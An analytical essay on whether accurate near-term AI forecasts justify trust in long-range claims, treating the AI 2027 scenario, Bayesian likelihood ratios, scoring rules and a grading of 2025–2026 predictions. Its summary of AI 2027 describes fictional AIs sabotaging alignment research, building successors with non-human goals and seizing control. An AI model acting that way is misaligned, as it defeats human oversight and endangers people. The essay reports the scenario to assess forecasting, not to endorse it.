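# Whether near-term AI forecasting records should shift trust in long-range AI claims

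## The forecasts in dispute and the claims they are used to support

A near-term AI forecast is a prediction that anyone can check within about two years, such as the score the best AI will reach on a coding test by the end of 2025. A long-range claim is about later AI, and nobody can check it yet. One such claim is that AI systems will take control away from humans; another is that businesses will need decades to put the systems' abilities to use. The same people often make both kinds of prediction, and when their near-term forecasts come true, they or their readers tend to cite that success as a reason to believe the long-range claims too.

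People with opposing views of AI's future cite near-term forecasting records to support their long-range claims. The fast view is that superhuman AI is likely within years and will then advance very quickly, while the slow view is that progress, or its effects on the world, will take decades. The best-known statement of the fast view is a scenario called AI 2027, and much of the dispute over track records is about it.

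### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes the next few years as if they had already happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced it. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. They published it on 3 April 2025 and said their goal was predictive accuracy. The story advances several months at a time until 2027, then month by month. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

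The early chapters of *AI 2027* predict fairly modest changes. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, and people online swap stories about the tasks these agents bungle. Coding agents take instructions over Slack and sometimes save a programmer days of work. By early 2026, AI has sped up progress in AI software to 1.5 times the pace humans alone would manage. These chapters can now be compared with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the depicted pace, and later at about 75%.

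People argue about the early chapters because of what happens in the later ones. Lifland described the later chapters in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AIs come close to doing all of its coding, and China steals the trained model. The AIs then speed up the research that produces better AIs, which speed it up further. About a year after AI takes over the coding, this loop produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is usually called takeoff.

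During the takeoff, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging the research meant to keep them in line. Someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and company representatives votes on whether to continue. In the race ending, the company continues, and the AIs build successors that share their goals instead of human ones. Robots build more robots from 2028. By 2030 the AIs run practically everything, and they kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which works, though the characters can't be sure beforehand that it will. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had tried to write a good ending for a world where a few months would not be enough, but couldn't come up with anything realistic.

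Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained, which differs from listing the most likely event at every step. If each month carries a 3% chance of a drastic event, the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, but a scenario that lists the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. Lifland and his co-authors therefore included specifics that they thought improbable. He recalls that they gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story. This makes the scenario hard to grade, because someone has to decide which sentences were forecasts and which were added to fill out the story.

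### The slow view

The slow view has no single text of this sort, and people arrive at it from different directions.

Some expect the technology itself to come late. Ege Erdil, a researcher then associated with the institute Epoch AI, answered AI 2027 within the month in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He expected AI to take over all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. His estimate started from the earnings of remote workers, which come to something like $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Growth that fast usually slows down, so he settled on a later date. He also doubted that AI could speed up AI research much without far more hardware, and put the chance of a tenfold acceleration within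 a decade at about 10%. He conceded that his arguments on this point were "not very strong".

Others are more concerned with how steep takeoff will be than with when it starts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a gradual takeoff because he thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the world before very powerful AI exists. His test, proposed in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. It's a bit of a stretch to call this slow, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent decades. The test also doesn't specify when any of this begins. Definitions of a slow takeoff differ too. AI Impacts, a research group, sets Christiano's test beside an older scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow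 takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On Bostrom's scale, the one-year takeoff in AI 2027 is moderate.

Others expect slow adoption, however capable AI becomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that other factors limit how fast they can do so. Companies must turn a model into products, users must learn to work with them, and organizations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control, their example of the last obstacle, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. In their view, better AI does not remove obstacles of this kind, and neither would AI that improves itself. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they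 answered that it would look pretty much like 2025.

A person can hold any of these positions without the others. Someone could expect AI to match top experts by 2028 and still think hospitals will take thirty years to reorganize around it. A forecasting success for "the slow view" therefore has to be credited to a specific one of these positions.

### Credences, milestones and dates

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erdil's 30% for remote work within ten years is a credence of 0.3.

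Forecasters also need to say what they are forecasting. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do almost everything, and people disagree about whether it is already here. The AI 2027 authors mostly work with narrower milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company with 1,000 engineers has reached it if, forced to choose, it would send the 1,000 home.
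- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the same kind of choice for research. Offered the best human researchers in the world on condition that they use no AI, the company would turn them down and keep its automated researchers.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): this is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is whether the AI, with a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

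In the charts of dates, "AGI" means TED-AI, which is close enough to Erdil's milestone for a rough comparison. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was 2028 and Erdil's was about 2045.

An even-odds date of this kind is a median: the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks likeliest. Readers often take the two for the same thing, and for AI forecasts they usually differ. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026:

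| Year | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 10% | 15% |
| 2028 | 15% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely single year for the event is 2028, but the median is 2030. The median is later because the distribution is lopsided. The event can't happen in the past, so only a few years before the peak can hold any probability, while many later years with 2% or 3% each add up to a lot. The forecaster gives a 70% probability that the event will not have happened by the end of 2028.

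Real forecasts can peak early and still have a long tail of later dates. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* describes Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI at the time. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030. The middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to after 2050. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, had a similar pattern for a milestone slightly more demanding than AC. One of its models, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of 2028 and an 80% range from 2025 to beyond 2050, with 2027 among the most likely years.

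*AI 2027* is named after its authors' modal year when it came out, though their medians were later. Alexander's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that he saw a one in five chance of things going that fast. Few readers remembered this. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay, a mistake that AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct. The authors did change their dates more than once. As of November 2026, they all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

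### The argument from the record

Alexander's announcement opens with the boldest form of the argument. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post about the next five years of AI. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, but he then acknowledged some exceptions. American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat humans at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The post is still impressive because it predicted models that reason in written steps and training runs costing $100 million more than a year before ChatGPT. AI 2027 lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario.

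When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest surged in the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Readers took the weak release as support for that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and rejected the argument, because in their view neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them.

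Kokotajlo has a more careful version, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lays out as a procedure. A forecaster writes down a detailed trajectory, later checks whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, and then stretches or compresses the rest to match. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, this puts AC in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The procedure assumes that the later events will happen in the order written and that only their dates can change.

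With its missing step filled in, the general argument goes like this:

1. This side was right about 2025 and 2026.
2. Being right about those years shows a sound model of AI progress, or good judgment.
3. The same model or judgment lies behind the side's claims about later decades.
4. So those claims deserve more trust than they did before.

The second premise depends on what the other side expected, because anyone judging a correct forecast should take into account the probability the rival gave the same outcome. If both sides expected coding agents to improve a great deal in 2025, the improvement favors neither, however vividly one of them described it. Whether the first premise holds also depends on who picks the predictions and whether "right, but at 75% of the speed" counts as right.

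The two sides probably agree on more than their reputations suggest. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were working on a joint statement with the AI 2027 authors. Lifland and Mechanize, a startup Erdil co-founded, disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial part of that disagreement is how much benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, reveal about progress towards it. Two people who disagree about this could forecast the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive.

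People who disagree about AI timelines find it especially easy to agree that something will not happen by a certain date. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at only about 9%, so a skeptic who said that 2026 would pass without AGI was agreeing with the most prominent holder of the fast view. The AI 2027 team has also moved its dates later and then earlier again, so it matters which of those dates a given success or failure counts for.

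The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, which he conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. If skill at forecasting the technology does not carry over to forecasting its social effects within five years, there is less reason to expect it to do so over decades. Some long-range claims may also depend on things that the early forecasts did not cover. Measurements inside AI companies can already test Erdil's doubt about AI speeding up its own research. But the race ending depends on what a superintelligence would want, and a correct forecast of coding scores or data-center spending is very weak evidence about that.

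## How much one correct or failed prediction should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs, can be used to calculate how much a correct or failed forecast should change a belief. The calculation requires knowing how probable each side thought the outcome was beforehand and how much the reader already believed each side.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is 4 to 1 and 50% is 1 to 1, or even odds. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

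posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one view divided by its probability under the rival view.

Suppose people with the fast view gave some event in 2025 a probability of 0.9, people with the slow view gave it 0.8, and it happened. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A reader who began at even odds between the two views should now be at 1.125 to 1 in favor of the fast view, or about 53%. Ten such correct predictions would raise the odds to about 3.2 to 1, or 76%, provided they are independent, meaning that whichever view is right, learning that one prediction came true doesn't change the probability of the others.

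People often take logarithms of likelihood ratios because adding is easier than multiplying. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence, and bits from independent pieces of evidence add up. In Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, five independent bits raise a person's belief from 50% to 67%, then 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. If one view gave an event a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.8, the event happening is 0.17 bits of evidence for the first view over the second.

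The statistician I. J. Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that he and Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans while breaking codes in the Second World War. A deciban is about a third of a bit and corresponds to a ratio of 5 to 4. Good considered it roughly the smallest amount of evidence that human judgment can perceive. The correct prediction in the example provides only half a deciban, which is probably too little for anyone to feel, so anyone who feels vindicated by it is overreacting.

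A reader's final probability also depends on their initial one. Arbital gives the example of an HIV screening test with a likelihood ratio of about 500 to 1, far stronger than anything in the AI forecasting record. If only one in 100,000 blood donors has the virus, a donor who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of having it. Similarly, a reader who initially gave the fast view a 5% probability would raise it to about 15% after the ten independent hits.

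If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.2, or one half. That is one bit of evidence against the fast view, and it would take almost six hits to offset it. A miss counts for more than a hit, but it should also be rarer. If the slow view's 0.8 is correct, the ratio will be 1.125 in 80% of cases and 0.5 in the other 20%, which averages to exactly 1. Good credits Turing with the general result that the expected ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is always 1. People who are confident and wrong should therefore expect many small gains and an occasional large loss.

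A correct prediction can multiply the odds in favor of a view by at most 1 divided by the probability the rival view gave the event. If the slow view gave an event a probability of 0.8, the event can multiply the odds in favor of the fast view by at most 1.25, even if the fast view was certain it would happen. The table shows invented pairs of forecasts. Its last column estimates how many independent questions of each kind it would take, on average, to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the fast view, assuming that the fast view's probabilities are correct.

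| Fast view's probability | Slow view's probability | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Questions to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.20 | about 120 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.50 | about 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.20 | about 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.14 | about 4 |

The rows differ in discriminating power, which is how well a prediction's outcome can distinguish between two views. Four questions on which the camps sharply disagree are more useful for this than a hundred on which they nearly agree. A real prediction's place in the table depends on what both camps wrote down. Forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen within a year tend to resemble the top row, whichever side makes them.

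### Predictions that share an assumption

AI forecasts are rarely independent. Suppose ten predictions all come true if companies keep training larger models at the recent pace, and all fail if they don't. If the probability that companies keep that pace is 0.9 on the fast view and 0.8 on the slow view, ten hits have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.125, the same as one hit. If each prediction also has a small, separate risk of failing, say 1% on the fast view and 2% on the slow view, the ratio for ten hits rises to about 1.25, still well below the 3.2 that ten independent hits would give.

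Failed predictions also count for less when they share a cause. Ten independent misses at these probabilities would count about 1,000 to 1 against the fast view, but ten misses that all follow from one delayed data center would count only about 2 to 1. A critic who counts those ten separately overstates the evidence, as does a supporter who counts related hits separately.

A forecaster can also deliberately exploit the correlation between questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster who wants to top the rankings should instead pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain, which produces an excellent score about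 half the time. The paper proposes testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the whole record. This is hard to do for AI, since 2025 and 2026 are part of the same investment boom.

### Why the number of hits is not enough

A claim such as "seven out of ten came true" isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the probabilities each view gave to the predictions. If the fast view gave each of ten independent predictions a probability of 0.9, its holders expected nine to come true. If the slow view gave each 0.8, then seven hits and three misses produce a likelihood ratio of about 0.29, which is evidence against the fast view at about 3.5 to 1.

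Suppose the fast view gave each of ten unlikely predictions a probability of 0.3, and the slow view gave each 0.05. If three come true, the likelihood ratio is about 25 to 1 in favor of the fast view, even though seven failed. Ranking this record and the previous one by number of hits would put them in the wrong order.

A correct prediction also deserves more credit if it was precise. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) adapts an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of thirty, so the second prediction is much riskier and the theory deserves much more credit if it is right. "AI will keep improving" is imprecise, like the first prediction. A score range on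 a named test by a named date is closer to the second, but it still deserves little credit if a rival theory predicted the same range.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the forecaster

A forecasting record can support a long-range claim in two ways, and people often mix them up.

The outcome may itself be evidence about the world. If AI systems improved quickly in 2025, that fact bears on how quickly they will improve later, whether or not anyone forecast it. How much it should change belief in a long-range claim depends on how probable the outcome was if the claim is true, compared with how probable it was if the claim is false. The effect usually weakens between a view about the speed of AI progress and a claim about its consequences. Suppose the ten independent hits move a reader from 50% to 76% on the fast view, and the reader thinks an AI takeover has a 20% chance if that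 view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The reader's probability of a takeover then rises from 15% to about 18%.

The outcome may instead be evidence about the forecaster's judgment, and so about how much to trust their other claims. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets each yes-or-no question right with probability 0.7, and an unskilled one with probability 0.5. Someone gets 7 out of 10 right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that they are skilled by 0.7/0.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, so the ten answers together multiply the odds by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3. A reader who started at 50% should now be about 69% confident that this person is skilled.

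Suppose that long-range claims of this kind turn out right 50% of the time when a skilled forecaster makes them and 30% of the time when an unskilled one does. Before seeing the record, the reader thought the forecaster was equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and so gave the claim a 40% chance of being right. After seeing a good record, the reader puts the chance that the forecaster is skilled at 69%. The claim's probability is now 0.69 × 50% + 0.31 × 30%, or about 44%, an increase of four percentage points.

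A longer record would raise the probability of the long-range claim only slightly. Ten correct predictions out of ten would bring it to about 49%, and even a thousand could not take it past 50%, because skilled forecasters are right about long-range claims only half the time. If short-range skill does not carry over at all, and both kinds of forecaster are right about 40% of long-range claims, the probability stays at 40% whatever the record. The 50% and 30% figures are invented, and only measurements of long-range accuracy could replace them.

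A reader can use both kinds of evidence, but multiplying their effects as if they were independent counts the same correct predictions twice. A reader who has already become more confident in rapid progress because of what happened in 2025 has less reason to be impressed by the forecaster's success.

### Scoring rules and the number of questions needed

Researchers who compare forecasters usually score the stated probabilities. The Brier score for a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 or 0.64. Lower is also better for the logarithmic score, −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something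 that then happens gets an infinite score.

The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. With base-2 logarithms, when a predicted event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.15 bits, and one who gave it 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.32 bits. The difference is the 0.17 bits calculated earlier. If two people answer the same independent questions, the difference between their total scores is the evidence, in bits, for one set of probabilities over the other.

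Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities. Accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals will become pope, and someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which one it will be.

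Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because forecasters get better scores on sets made up mostly of unlikely events than on sets of difficult questions. On events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that figure gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better, while the best possible average on coin tosses is 0.25.

Telling which of two forecasters is better can take hundreds of questions. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions. When one forecaster's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and the other's by 15, the better forecaster won only about three times in four. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation comparing a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with imperfect ones. With 100 questions and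 a fairly large gap in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take more than 200 questions, and more still if the questions were correlated. For 2025 and 2026, both sides gave probabilities on far fewer shared AI questions than that.

Identifying the best forecaster in a large field is even harder. Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. Those forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while some of the worse ones happened to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. The effect fades if even the best contestants make sizable errors, and real contestants make more similar mistakes than simulated ones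 do. Still, many people published predictions about AI in 2025, and those mentioned afterwards are mostly the ones who did well.

### Track records as a reason to trust an expert

Philosophers have asked the same question about people who can't follow the experts' arguments. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can look at how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, and each one's credentials and possible biases, but Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence.

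Goldman argues that novices who can't judge a field can still sometimes tell who has been right in it, because a statement can be out of their reach at one time and easy to check at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there that day will know. If someone's statements of this kind keep turning out true, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is. The inference is stronger when the question had many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of tens of thousands, because a lucky guess is then less likely.

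This supports taking near-term AI forecasts seriously, especially detailed ones. But in Goldman's account, a novice uses an expert's past answers to judge the expert's answer to a new question in the same field. An astronomer who has predicted eclipses correctly earns trust about the next eclipse, and somewhat less about whether there is life on Mars. Applying Goldman's account to long-range AI claims therefore requires deciding whether next year's benchmark scores and the goals of a superintelligence belong to the same field.

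Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that novices can't make that decision. He argues that in disputes that persist, the experts also disagree about who was right before and whether it is relevant now, and settling this takes expertise the novice lacks. In his example, if your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can replace brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy thinks that when a track record could settle a dispute, people have usually already used it to do so.

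His objection is only partly convincing for AI. A forecast with a number, a date and a named test leaves little room for argument about whether it came true, and anyone can look up the result. But he seems right about relevance, because the two camps disagree about what benchmarks reveal, and a reader who can't assess their arguments can't use the scores to decide between them.

### Severe tests

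In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if it fits the data and would very probably have fit them less well had it been false. By this standard, a prediction that both camps made is not a severe test of either camp's view.

So far this agrees with the likelihood ratio. The two differ over whether it matters how people chose what to count. Mayo describes a medical researcher whose trial finds no benefit from a drug and who then searches through patients by age, sex and other traits until some group appears to have done better. The likelihood ratio for that group can strongly favor the drug, but the search would probably have found some such group even if the drug were useless. Mayo objects that the ratio is the same whether the researcher named the group in advance or went looking for it.

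A supporter who searches hundreds of a forecaster's old posts and comes back with ten hits is doing the same thing. Someone using Bayes' rule can allow for this by describing the evidence fully, as ten hits that a motivated person could find among hundreds of statements. That result was likely whether or not the forecaster had any skill, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This step is easy to forget, and a list of predictions fixed in advance makes it unnecessary.

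Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's measure of severity ignores the rival hypothesis. They use her example of a plant that discharges warm water, where 153 degrees Fahrenheit would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. On Mayo's measure, the claim that the true temperature is above 153 gets a severity of only 0.16, whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. They find this absurd because in the second case something has obviously gone badly wrong. The example isn't entirely persuasive, since 152 is below 153 whatever the normal temperature is, and the urge to act comes from the consequences of being wrong. They make a stronger case for the broader point that how hard a test is depends on how different the rival's predictions were, so measuring severity requires information about those predictions.

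Mayo's reply concerns which rival hypothesis is used for comparison. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it gives an infinite likelihood ratio in favor of the hypothesis that 90% are white. But it does little to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Many people in 2025 compared the fast view with the idea that AI progress had stalled, and rapid progress since then is strong evidence against a stall. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over all remote work in three years or in twenty, because people who expected twenty hadn't predicted a stall either.

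## What was forecast for 2025 and 2026 and what happened

Three sets of forecasts for 2025 and 2026 contain enough numbers to grade: the AI 2027 scenario, a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025, and a panel of experts who have been answering monthly questions since the summer of 2025. AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, while the survey and the panel mostly predicted slower progress.

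### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade AI 2027 with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as depicted.

The first step is to find a multiplier for each prediction. SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The top score was 72% at the start of the AI 2027 scenario, which predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the simplest calculation gives a multiplier of about 0.2. For other predictions it is easier to compare times. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI, which started at $300 billion, took about six months to reach that valuation, which gives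 a multiplier of about 0.33. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own multiplier for valuation was 0.44, so different methods can give different multipliers for the same prediction.

The second step is to average the multipliers. In February 2026 this gave about 65%.

The third step is to adjust the scenario's dates for the slower pace. The scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

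Lifland and Kokotajlo have raised the multiplier twice since then. A note they added to the February grading puts it at about 75% as of July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, gives a range of 70–90%. Part of the rise is real, since revenue and valuations grew quickly in the spring. But the August figure also rests on a different list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which must have raised the figure because the SWE-bench miss was among them. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which probably lowered it because those had mostly been on schedule. The change from 65% to about 80% is therefore not a measurement of AI speeding up.

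### How much the figure depends on the grader's choices

Seven of the fifteen predictions in the February grading were about compute, the computing power that AI companies have or use. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on whether they used means or medians. Without grouping by category, the mean of the fifteen predictions is 75% and the median is 84%.

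A hypothetical example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose all seven compute predictions have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight predictions, spread over four categories, have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, but the average over categories is 0.6, because compute is only one of the five categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories because they are much less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their reason is fair, and the choice also made their own scenario look worse.

 

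The accuracy of the AI 2027 team's time horizon forecast depends on which of two curves is used to grade it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The evaluation group METR measures it for software tasks. At 80% reliability, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team had shared with readers mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that pace. A strict grader would use 0.66 because readers saw that graph, but 1.04 is more useful for judging the underlying model.

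The 17% score in February for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, is hard to interpret because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where uplift stood when the scenario began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they originally thought AI was speeding up research 1.3 times in April 2025 and would reach 1.6 times by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. The rise is 0.3 in both cases, so the prediction of the rise was correct. But if they compare the new end point with the old starting point, the rise is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.3. Kokotajlo made this point in a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, saying that uplift had risen about as fast as expected but was lower throughout. The forecast was still wrong, because AI was less useful to researchers than the scenario said.

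### Hits and misses in AI 2027

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
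| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China centralizes its AI projects | by mid-2026 | had not happened |

The forecast for annualized revenue (what a company would earn in a year at its current rate) was the most clearly accurate, although by September 2026 it was much too low. Valuation fell short of the forecast in 2025 but had roughly caught up by the spring of 2026, when the scenario predicted $1 trillion.

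Many of the descriptive passages also held up. Companies advertised agents that run errands, and few people used them. Coding agents took on longer jobs with less supervision, but they didn't especially work through Slack or Teams as the scenario had predicted. Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit. A long passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out, and Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that it was an easy prediction.

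The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute. The authors say they would probably have heard by now if that had happened. The leading company in the scenario is also secure against organized crime and insider threats, which Anthropic and OpenAI were not. The authors say their biggest error was about public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, and they now wonder whether they should have picked another, because AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but the forecast should still count as a miss, because forecasters who can change the measure afterwards can make almost any prediction look correct.

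The research speed-up has since moved ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. The scenario did well on this measure but the team's more recent forecast did badly, so "the AI 2027 team's record" is ambiguous unless the forecast is specified.

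### Outside graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, and outsiders have mostly reused their numbers. Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmarks and data centers. This is a fair criticism of how the parts were weighted, though Second Thoughts corrected its post after Lifland and Kokotajlo explained the 17%.

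Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds AI 2027's technical forecasts roughly on track and its forecast about China wrong. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Nardo sees a similar split between the forecasts about technology and those about society in Kokotajlo's 2021 post. No outsider seems to have rescored all fifteen of AI 2027's numerical predictions from scratch, which would be useful for a skeptic to do.

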